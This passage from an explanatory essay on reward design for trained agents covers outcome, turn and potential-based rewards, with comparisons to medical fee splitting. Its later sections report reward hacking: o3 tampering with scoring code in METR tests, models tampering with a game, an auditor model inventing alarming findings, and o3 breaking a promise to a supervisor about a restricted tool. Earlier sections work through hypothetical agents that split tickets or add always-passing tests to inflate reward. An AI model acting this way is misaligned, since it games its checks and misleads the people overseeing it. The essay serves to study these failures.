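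They first trained the models on about 2,000 example conversations, then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with eight attempts per task. The table shows Qwen3-32B's success rates on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The reinforcement learning used retail and airline tasks from an earlier version of that benchmark, but no telecom tasks.

| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
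| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Examples only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% |
| Examples, then outcome reward | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

The agents also didn't keep adding steps. The number of turns rose at first and then settled at about 21 to 23, while responses stayed about the same length. Agents made fewer calls to a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts, and a tool that passed the customer to a human. This fits a reward that gives nothing for extra calls. The study shows that outcome rewards can work for this kind of task, but it can't show that they work better than rewards for individual steps because Zhao and colleagues didn't train a comparison group with those rewards.

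An outcome reward covers only what the designer checks. In the original version of the tasks, an agent also failed if it didn't tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement because it made tool use harder for models to learn. Their agents could therefore earn the full point for updating the database without answering the customer's question. Similarly, a hospital whose quality score doesn't measure pain could do less to relieve it without lowering its score.

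An outcome reward doesn't prevent padding either. The redundant searches that Ye and colleagues found suggest that an agent may keep making calls that carry no penalty if one of them might help.

### When success is rare

Under group-relative training, an outcome reward teaches the agent something only when some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

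$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

Here are the results for groups of eight.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Long tasks can easily fall into the top rows. If a task has 20 necessary steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task only about 1% of the time. It will then learn nothing from more than nine groups in ten, even though it does most of the steps correctly.

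Even a mixed group doesn't show which steps mattered. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, GRPO reinforces everything the agent did in it, including a pointless search. Over many attempts, pointless searches should appear in both failures and successes, so their effects should roughly cancel out, but this takes a long time when few attempts succeed.

Training on examples helps by making early successes more common. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the model that skipped the examples did worse on all three customer-service domains. On BFCL Multi-Turn, a separate test of tool use, it scored 19.3%, about the same as before any training, while the model with both stages scored 28.4%.

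### Rewarding each turn can do worse

Rewards for individual turns are meant to solve this problem, but they can make training worse. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same kind of airline tasks. Their first set of turn rewards gave 1 point for a tool call that exactly matched a reference solution, 0.3 for looking something up, and 0.1 for changing a record in a way the reference didn't include. It deducted 0.1 points for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call.

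| Training | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward, ordinary GRPO | 480 | 54.0% |
| Outcome reward, turn-by-turn version of GRPO | 60 | 68.0% |
| First set of turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| Revised turn rewards | Not given | 69.5% |

The first turn rewards did 14 points worse than the successful run with an outcome reward. But Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of that gap to a lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and only about four points to the rewards themselves. One run with an outcome reward also fell to 54%, so rewarding only the result did not guarantee success.

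They attribute the remaining gap to how the lookup reward affected training, not to padding or splitting. Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so rewarding them gave the model little useful information. In a failed attempt, the reward raised a lookup's training signal by only about 0.05, while the penalty for failing lowered it by about 0.87, so training discouraged lookups that the designers had meant to encourage.

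Modecrua and colleagues then measured how often each kind of call appeared in successful and failed attempts. They removed the reward for lookups and turned the reward for other record changes into a penalty. They also changed how the training algorithm combined turn and outcome rewards. The revised version scored highest, but it beat the best outcome reward by only 1.5 points. That is a difference of three successes in 200 test runs, which is too small to show that one method is better.

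The comparison suggests that more frequent rewards don't necessarily help, but they can do at least as well as the outcome reward, as the revised rewards did. However, the revised rewards need a reference solution for every training task, as do the F1 rewards for tool calls.

### When an agent can open its own tasks

In both customer-service studies, the designers supplied the tasks and each training episode contained only one, so the agent couldn't create another task to earn a second reward. A company that lets its coding agent open tickets removes this protection, because the agent then controls how many finished results it can be rewarded for. If the company gives 3 points for each ticket whose result passes a final check, the agent can split one postcode repair into three tickets and earn 9 points.

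The company can avoid this by attaching the reward to the customer's request. The agent may open as many tickets as it finds useful, but it earns 3 points in total when the checkout page works. This is equivalent to setting one price for an episode of care, with the customer's report as the trigger.

The agent should also get a single reward for the whole repair when it hands parts of it to helper agents. The company can reward each helper for finishing its part, which can help train the helpers without giving the main agent a reason to create more parts. But if the company adds those rewards to the main agent's return, the main agent gains by dividing the work among as many helpers as possible.

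An agent can also avoid deductions by moving work outside the boundary. If the company deducts 0.1 points for each tool call, an agent that makes 20 calls for a repair loses 2 points. If it hands the repair to a helper with a single call, it loses only 0.1, unless the company also counts the helper's calls. A hospital gains in the same way when an independent clinic does its tests before the bundle begins.

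The agent could also do an incomplete repair, so that the customer has to come back. This earns more only if the total reward the agent is trained to maximize includes rewards from later requests. An agent trained on one request per episode would gain nothing, but an agent trained on a whole month of requests might. The company could treat any new report about the same page within 30 days as part of the original request, as Germany does with some hospital readmissions. But the agent would then get no reward for repairing a new fault on that page, so it would have little reason to repair it before the 30 days were over.

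## Can a reward be written so that splitting earns nothing?

A reward can be written this way if the designer can measure how much of the job is done. The agent gains reward when that measure rises and loses the same amount when it falls, so its total depends on where it started and finished, not on how many steps it took. The method is only as good as the measure, and a small change to the rule can let the agent earn more by splitting again.

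### Rewarding the change

Ng and colleagues worked out the general form. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it earns an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting, this is the new potential minus the old one.

Suppose the company writes four acceptance tests for the postcode repair before the coding agent starts, and the agent can't edit them. All four fail at first. Let $\Phi$ be the share of tests that pass, and assume no discounting.

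| What the agent does | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs everything in one step | +1 | 1 |
| Repairs it in four steps, passing one more test each time | +0.25 four times | 1 |
| Repairs everything, undoes it and repairs it again | +1, −1, +1 | 1 |
| Repairs everything, then renames ten variables | +1, then 0 ten times | 1 |
| Repairs half and stops | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The number of tickets the agent opens along the way doesn't affect the reward. Renaming variables is neither rewarded nor penalized, so this reward doesn't discourage padding.

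Rewarding a state at every time step can also make an agent put off submitting its work. Rewarding the change avoids this because a working page earns its reward only once. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares rewarding the current value of $\Phi$ with rewarding its improvement, using simulated humanoid robots. Rewarding improvement made learning only marginally faster, but the results depended less on the size of the rewards.

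### Why the route doesn't matter

Suppose an attempt passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to

$$(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)) + (\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)) + \dots + (\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})) = \Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the agent divides its work into more steps, it only adds more terms that cancel.

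With discounting, the reward at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ times its value:

$$\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t).$$

These terms cancel in the same way, leaving a total of $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. This is why $F$ contains a $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, repairing the page earns 0.99 and undoing the repair loses 1. The undoing comes one step later, so its discounted loss is also 0.99.

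Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a potential function to the heights on a map. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whatever the route. In the case of the bicycle that rode in circles, suppose each move loses 1 point and each move toward the goal also earns 3. Going forward and back then gains 1 point. If each move away from the goal also loses 3 points, the same round trip loses 2 points, which is just the penalty for making two moves.

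Some tasks, however, require the agent to repeat a loop. A lap of Boat Race ends where it began, so a potential based on the boat's position gives nothing for completing one. The designer would have to add a count to the state, such as the hidden score for clockwise progress. If $\Phi$ is that count, a lap earns 8 points and stepping on and off an arrow square earns 0. This would distinguish the two policies, which earn the same total under the game's own rewards.

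### What happens at the end

The potential at the end of a task can affect which attempt does best, but the potential at the start can't, because it is the same for every attempt. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent earns about 110 by choosing the first and 990 by choosing the second, so the potential makes it prefer the state that gives no reward.

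Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a training episode ends, including when it runs out of time. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. The extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ in every episode, so they can't favor one episode over another.

In the ticket example, the agent would gain 1 point by repairing the page and lose it by submitting the repair. The company would therefore need a separate reward for the result, such as 3 points if the checkout page works. The potential only moves part of that reward earlier, so that the agent gets an early signal that it is making progress.

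The company could also let the agent keep the final potential. An agent that got half the tests to pass would then earn 0.5 points even if the page still didn't work. This changes what the agent is trying to maximize, though a designer may want to reward partial success. In either case, the agent can't gain by splitting or undoing its work.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ doesn't change which policies are optimal. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the extra rewards, this becomes

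$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action available in that state loses the same amount of value, so the best action is still the best. The relation also holds for the returns of any other policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

The proof assumes that $\Phi$ depends only on the state. Without discounting, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a state it can't leave, where the reward and the potential are both zero.

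Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary in a limited sense. An extra reward that isn't a change in potential may make a worse policy look optimal in some environment, but it won't in every environment. For example, the cleaning robot that earned a point for each disposal was safe because it couldn't take dirt back out of the bin. A designer can therefore use other rewards if they know the environment well enough, but otherwise can rely only on potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a particular task.

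The theorem is about the best policy, which training may take a long time to find. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid. They set the potential of each square to the best return available from it, which is the most informative potential possible. The agent estimated the return from each action and updated its estimates with experience. It learned quickly when all the estimates started at 0, but when they all started at −1 or 1, it still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

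Wiewiora's result helps explain this. For several common algorithms, adding the rewards $F$ has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the agent's starting estimates. The potential therefore influences where the agent explores early on. A poorly chosen potential can slow the agent down, even though it doesn't change what the agent should eventually learn.

Discounting can also make the immediate reward misleading. Suppose $\Phi$ is the share of 200 tests that pass, and the agent gets one more test to pass, raising $\Phi$ from 0.9 to 0.905. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the immediate reward is $0.99 \times 0.905 - 0.9$, or about −0.004. The agent loses a little reward for making progress, although the total is still correct. Müller and Kudenko show that this happens with any positive potential when the improvement is small enough.

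### Two ways to limit step scores

A language model's reasoning steps can be rewarded in a similar way. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, a model learned to write empty steps. Gao and colleagues then tried two other rules, which they call Delta and Clip.

Under Delta, a step earns its own score minus the score of the next step. If a solution has $K$ steps with scores $p_1, \dots, p_K$, step $k$ earns

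$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

For example, four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. The total is 0.9, the score of the first step. The other scores cancel, so a solution with 140 steps can earn no more from its step scores than a solution with two. A correct answer also earns its usual 5 points.

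The language model can still learn from the process reward model which steps are good. Under Delta, the rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score plus the reward for the answer, so a step no longer gets credit for the scores of later steps. The last step gets credit only for the answer.

Delta isn't completely neutral about splitting. A solution written as a single step earns no step reward, so the model has a reason to write two steps, but no reason to write three. The total also depends on how the solution opens, and an empty opening can score highly. The process reward model scored "Understand pattern" at 0.98. But an empty opening can earn at most 1 point, and only once.

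Clip instead sets a threshold $\eta$ and gives each step

$$\min(p_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

If the threshold is 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.6 loses 0.2. The model can't gain by adding steps, because no step earns more than zero. But extra steps can lose points, so Clip favors solutions with fewer steps, as taking the minimum does. Suppose the process reward model mistakenly gives one correct step in ten a score of 0.7. A correct solution then loses 0.1 points on average if it has ten steps and 0.01 if it has one. When Gao and colleagues repeated steps in a finished solution, its total under Clip fell further with each repetition.

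| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

These results are for the same small model that had collapsed with summed scores. Gao and colleagues also tested Clip and Delta together on five other models. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, the combination raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points for five of the six models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the other. The two rules clearly prevented the collapse, but because these differences are so small, there is much weaker evidence that the step scores then taught the models anything extra.

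### Charging an agent for broken code

Potentials are a more natural fit for software agents, since tests can measure the state of a program directly. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair bugs that came with two sets of tests: those that failed at the start and had to pass by the end, and those that already passed and had to keep passing.

Each time the agent changed the code, the system made the same change to a separate copy of the project and ran the tests there. The agent could carry on working in the meantime, so the testing added only about two seconds per attempt. If $p$ is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed and $b$ the share of working tests that it has broken, the potential is

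$$\Phi = p - 0.1\,[b > 0] - 0.5\,b,$$

where the square brackets equal 1 if anything is broken and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and the agent breaks ten of them. The potential falls by 0.1 for breaking anything and by 0.05 for the share it broke, or 0.15 in total. When the agent repairs the damage, it gains the same 0.15, so it can't make a profit by breaking code and repairing it. (In training, Cui and colleagues multiply all these amounts by 0.2.)

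A smaller potential rewards the agent for finding the files it needs. A relevant file counts for 0.2 once its name appears in the agent's search results and for 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The system keeps the highest value reached for each file, so the agent earns nothing by opening the same file again. The system needs a list of relevant files from a known solution.

Each step gets credit for the change in potential it causes, plus a smaller share of later changes, so a search that leads to a repair gets some of the credit for the repair. Cui and colleagues add this credit to the usual signal, which is based on whether the whole attempt succeeded. The table compares versions of Qwen3.5-9B on two benchmarks of software bugs.

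| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Turns | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| SWE-MILE without potentials | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison. Adding the potentials raised the success rate by 4.4 and 4.6 points, and the agents needed about 30% fewer turns.

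A difference in the outcome reward may also explain some of the reduction in turns. If an agent passed all the tests but kept working until it hit a limit, SWE-MILE reduced its outcome reward according to how long it had continued. An agent that passed all the tests at turn 50 but kept going until the limit at turn 200 earned 0.25 instead of 1. In the version without potentials, every such attempt earned 0.6, so agents had less reason to stop promptly.

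The results also don't show how often agents broke working code and then repaired it. They are good evidence that an agent can learn from this kind of reward, but only the arithmetic shows that the agent gains nothing from repetition.

### Progress through a list of checks

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach for agents that operate everyday apps. In one example, a user wants to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and turn off two other alarms, Gym and Work. Three automatic checks determine whether the agent has succeeded. ProCredit runs them after every turn and uses the share that pass, multiplied by 0.5, as the potential. It leaves out any check that already passed at the start.

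An attempt's score is its outcome reward, 1 or 0, plus half of its progress at the end. Suppose one agent reads the list of alarms and declares the job done, a second moves the wake-up alarm and turns off the Gym alarm but forgets the Work alarm, and a third does everything. They score 0, 0.33 and 1.5. An outcome reward alone would give the first two agents the same score.

ProCredit compares these totals across attempts and also compares individual turns. Each turn gets credit for the outcome and for the progress made from that turn onward. A turn that switches off an alarm therefore gets more credit than the next turn, and the difference is exactly the reward for that alarm. If the agent switches an alarm back on and later switches it off again, the loss and the gain cancel.

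Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Each figure in the table is an average of three training runs.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 66.32% | 72.79% | 75.00% |
| Best of four outcome-only methods | 67.46% | 76.96% | 78.45% |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.40% | 74.78% | 76.41% |
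| ProCredit | 71.53% | 78.15% | 78.65% |

ProCredit did best at every model size, but its lead over the best outcome-only method shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2 as the models got larger. On harder tasks, some of them in apps the models hadn't trained on, the lead was 3.9 points for the smallest model and about 1 point for the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models gain less because they fail less often. With the smallest model, 55% of the groups in which every attempt failed still contained differences in progress that the model could learn from.

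The version of GRPO that uses final progress is the most informative comparison, because it gives each attempt the same total reward that ProCredit would. It did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. The progress rewards telescope, so an algorithm that uses only their total has no information about when the progress happened. To get the full benefit of a potential, the designer also needs a training algorithm that gives credit to individual turns.

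Ma and colleagues chose not to set the final potential to zero, because that would erase the differences between failed attempts. They prove that this choice leaves the optimal policies unchanged if some policy can complete the task with certainty. Otherwise, the agent may settle for partial success. Suppose one approach always passes 80% of the checks but never all of them, and scores 0.4. Another completes the task one time in five and passes no checks the rest of the time, for an average score of 0.3. An agent that maximizes its average score will take the first approach and never complete the task.

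Discounting gives an agent a reason to avoid padding, but when it was tested with ProCredit, it removed turns the agent needed. At $\gamma = 0.95$, each extra turn takes 5% off the later rewards that count toward earlier turns. ProCredit's success rate fell by about 3, 10 and 13 points for the three model sizes. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model took 24 turns on average instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

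### A cap that makes splitting pay

The rewards cancel only if the agent gains and loses at the same rate. Suppose a designer worries that one large change will dominate training, and limits every reward to between −0.1 and 0.1. The agent breaks something that lowers the potential by 0.3, but loses only 0.1. It then repairs the damage in three equal steps and earns 0.1 for each. The program is back where it started, but the agent has gained a net reward of 0.2 and can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

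SWE-MILE has a cap of this kind for tasks in which the agent writes a whole software project. The potential in these tasks is the number of passing acceptance tests, which can run to hundreds or thousands. Each test is worth 0.1 points, but the agent can gain at most 0.3 points or lose at most 0.6 in a single step. If the agent breaks 12 tests at once, it loses 0.6. If it then repairs them three at a time, it gains 0.3 in each of four steps, or 1.2 in total, for a net gain of 0.6.

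Cui and colleagues' training algorithm probably wouldn't teach an agent to break tests and collect rewards for repairing them, because it gives credit to each step separately. The step that breaks the tests loses 0.6 points and gets a share of the rewards for the later repairs. With their settings, that share is always less than 0.54, however many repairs follow, so the step's credit for progress is still negative. An algorithm that compared only the total rewards of different attempts could easily favor an attempt that gained reward this way.

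The cap affects honest work more directly. An agent that gets 12 new tests to pass in one step earns 0.3 points, while an agent that does so in four steps earns 1.2. Giving credit step by step doesn't remove the incentive to split the work. The first of the four steps earns 0.3 for its own progress and about 0.15 from the steps after it, which is more than the single large step earns.

There is no clear sign that the agents exploited this. On NL2Repo-Bench, one of the two whole-project benchmarks, agents trained with SWE-MILE took 90 turns on average and scored 33.1, while agents trained with GRPO took 124 turns and scored 28.0. SWE-MILE also led to fewer turns and a higher score on the other benchmark. But an agent can split its edits into smaller pieces while saving turns elsewhere, so lower turn counts don't rule out exploitation.

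A designer who wants smaller rewards can change the potential instead of capping its changes. For example, $\Phi$ could be the square root of the number of passing tests. Going from 0 to 100 tests would then earn 10 points instead of 100, and losing them all would subtract 10. This doesn't put a fixed limit on each step, but it keeps gains and losses equal. Ignoring losses is the worst option, because it turns the potential back into an event reward for progress, which the agent can earn repeatedly.

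### When the agent can inflate the potential

Suppose the company defines $\Phi$ as the number of tickets the agent has closed, which is a valid potential function because the list of tickets is part of the state. If the agent keeps the final potential, it earns 3 points by splitting one repair into three tickets, just as it would with a reward for each ticket. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the final state has a higher potential with three closed tickets than with one. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel the 3 points, but the potential would still steer the agent toward closing tickets during training.

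Measuring the share of tests that pass instead of the number doesn't solve the problem if the agent controls the list of tests. If two of four tests pass, $\Phi$ is 0.5. The agent can add six tests that always pass and raise $\Phi$ to 0.8 without repairing anything. The company therefore has to write the tests in advance and stop the agent from changing them. SWE-MILE protects its tests this way and penalizes agents that try to edit them.

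Even a fixed set of tests can be a poor measure of the work. The agent could write a page that accepts only the postcodes in the tests, and $\Phi$ would rise to 1. The tests may also cover some parts of the job much more thoroughly than others. If nine tests are about postcodes and one is about payment, an agent can reach 0.9 even if no customer can pay. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-MILE doesn't account for the importance of individual tests.

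For some jobs, a potential is safe but not very useful. The postcode bug comes from one faulty line, so all four tests may start to pass together. The agent then gets no reward for progress until it finishes, which is little better than an outcome reward. Ma and colleagues note that their method offers no extra guidance within an attempt when there are only one or two checks, or when all the checks pass on the last turn.

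Other jobs, such as writing a useful report or giving a customer good advice, have no reliable checks. For these, a designer could use a learned model's score as the potential. The agent would then gain nothing by adding steps that left the score unchanged. But if it kept the final potential, it could still gain by producing work that the model scored too highly. Ma and colleagues warn against using the agent's own predictions of its progress, because training can improve those predictions without making the agent any better at the task.

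## How far does the evidence from medical payment carry over to trained agents?

The analogy between doctors and agents assumes that both do more of whatever is rewarded, that both know more about their work than the insurer or trainer rewarding it, and that both are rewarded per event. If these conditions lead doctors to split procedures, they should lead agents to split tasks. The third assumption holds by design for any agent given per-event rewards. It is much less clear that agents respond to rewards the way doctors respond to payment, or that trainers know as little about the work as insurers do. The analogy also leaves out everything that discourages doctors from splitting procedures.

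### The same sums, different losses

The condition for a profitable split is the same for blood tests and reasoning steps, so we don't need evidence from medical payment to know that a flat fee rewards splitting.

A split bill costs an insurer money even if the patient gets the same care. A company loses nothing directly when its coding agent earns 9 points for a repair instead of 3, because a reward is only a number. The loss comes later, if training has made the agent better at opening tickets than at repairing pages.

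An insurer that expects some splitting can also allow for it by lowering every fee. If tickets are the only source of reward, a trainer who uses GRPO gains nothing by halving the reward per ticket, because GRPO normalizes rewards and so cancels the change. The hundreds of millions of dollars that laboratories repaid in the 1990s therefore can't be used to estimate how much damage splitting does in training.

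### Learning to split without knowing the price

A doctor can read the fee schedule, notice that two visits pay more than one, and book a second visit. An agent in training often doesn't see the reward rule, but training can still teach it to split one action into several.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this takes little understanding. In one experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train a policy that was just a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and could also have a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. It couldn't spread if no action had it.

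An agent could therefore learn to open more tickets even when its reward doesn't depend on them, if the attempts that repair the most bugs also open the most tickets. So a rising ticket count during training doesn't prove that the agent is rewarded for opening tickets.

The agent also has to happen to try a split before training can reinforce it, which may take a long time, while a laboratory could have started splitting panels the day Medicare's new prices took effect in 2018. But each laboratory decides for itself, and some may never change. All of an agent's attempts come from one policy, so a habit that starts slowly can end up in nearly all of them.

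### Incentives a model can read

Language models can respond to some incentives without any training on them, because they can read about those incentives in a prompt or a file. The experiments on this involve other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with the program that scores the model's work, and didn't measure splitting.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated on two sets of programming and research tasks. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set, HCAST. On the other, RE-Bench, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs.

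On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, much as a doctor can look up Medicare's fees. METR suggests this made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and they used different supporting software, so visibility may explain only part of the gap.

The model earned no reward for its scores in these tests. METR interprets the cheating as behavior o3 learned in training and carried over to similar tasks. An important difference from medicine is that a trained model can keep splitting actions after the reward has gone, while a surgeon has little reason to split a bill that nobody will pay.

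Gerson and Aditya varied the incentive directly in a preliminary study of models playing tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board. The opponent was too strong for the models to beat easily. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss lost 1 point. The models could tamper with the game or buy hints that gave the best next move. The researchers varied the price of a hint and ran each model 20 times at each price.

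GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro increasingly chose tampering over hints as the point penalty for each hint rose. When the penalty was 11 points, so that taking even one hint made a win worth no more than a loss, they almost never took one. Less capable models, such as o3-mini, often took hints even at that penalty.

This tests the effect of price more cleanly than most of the medical studies, because only the price changed. However, the prompt told the models to set a record and said they would need a positive score, so models that avoided expensive hints were partly following instructions. A model that expected to need two hints couldn't finish with a positive score once they cost 5 points each. The results also compare only runs in which the model bought a hint or tried to cheat, so they don't give the overall rate of cheating.

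The same design would work for studying splitting. A company could tell a model that each closed ticket earns 3 points and vary the deduction for each extra ticket from 0 to 4. If the model opened far fewer tickets once the deduction passed 3, it would be responding to the marginal reward, as the argument from medicine assumes.

### Models that look for the grader

Some models may learn a more general habit of working out what earns reward and then doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeking model represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. A model can also earn high rewards without representing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example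 of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit.

They studied checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents about what different people and systems wanted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

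| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large difference comes from the honesty documents. The model mostly kept its promise after learning from them that the grader wanted honesty, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished.

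Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints generally sided with the grader more. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that it did not appear in an attempted replication with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

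*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when training should favor reward-seeking. Each attempt either reasons about the reward or relies on a habit specific to the task. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that reason about the reward. In the simplest version of this kind of competition, $p$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)(R_s-R_h),$$

where $R_s$ is the average reward with such reasoning and $R_h$ the average reward without it. The toy model also lets both approaches improve with practice and carry over to other tasks. If reward-seeking earns more on average and carries over at least as well as the habits do, training on more varied tasks makes it more likely to win.

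The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a more formal framework for measuring what makes a trait spread, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They predict that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The different results for o3 and Olmo would fit this prediction if o3's training was more varied, but the two studies don't isolate that factor.

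An agent rewarded for each ticket might learn to open extra tickets, a habit that helps it only where tickets earn reward. It might instead learn to find out what the grader counts and produce more of it, which would also work for reasoning steps and tool calls. An agent with this second habit could start splitting its actions as soon as it read about a new reward rule, much as a doctor could split services after reading a new fee schedule.

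A surgeon can usually look up the fee for a procedure, but a trained agent may have to guess what earns reward, and it could guess wrong. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognize a test of its alignment but conclude that following every instruction will earn reward, when the test rewards refusing dangerous ones.

### What the payer can see

An insurer mostly sees billing codes, which is why the Ohio prosecutors had to turn to patients' medical records. A trainer, by contrast, can record everything an agent did and can often restart an attempt from the middle.

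Gerson and Aditya restarted each of four o3 games 20 times from just before and just after each action. They found that trying to read hidden game code early on made o3 more likely to cheat later, even though the attempt failed. An insurer can't rerun a patient's treatment in this way to see whether the surgeon schedules one visit or two.

Trainers can also change the rule quickly. Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. The model exploited their first two rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which proved harder to exploit. They also had to include models with no hidden behaviors to keep false alarms low. To see what the auditor had learned, they grouped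 81,000 transcripts by strategy. These transcripts are a far more detailed record than Medicare has of how doctors work.

But someone still has to recognize the problem in the record. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Each method caught cases that the other missed, and both produced so many false alarms that people had to review the results. An agent's tickets are easy to count, but it takes someone who understands the code to judge whether a repair needed three of them.

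A trainer can sometimes avoid that judgment by training the same model again under a different reward, whereas Medicare had to select metropolitan areas at random to make a similar comparison.

### What holds doctors back

Few laboratories split their panels in 2018, although billing extra codes cost almost nothing. They may have held back out of fear of prosecution, concern about having to repay the money, or habit.

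Splitting a reasoning step also takes a model almost no extra work, but the model can't lose a medical license or go to prison. A designer who used the laboratories' restraint in 2018 to predict how much an agent would split could therefore be badly wrong. The endoscopy results are no better for predicting this, because much of what affects a doctor's schedule has no equivalent in training.

METR offers a more direct comparison, because it also had people attempt its tasks. These people earned more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. They might have tampered with the scoring more often if those options hadn't existed.

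Instructions had little effect on o3. On one task, METR told it either to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. Safety training could give a model something closer to a professional norm. But the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, and a norm with that dependence wouldn't prevent the model from splitting actions wherever splitting earned reward.

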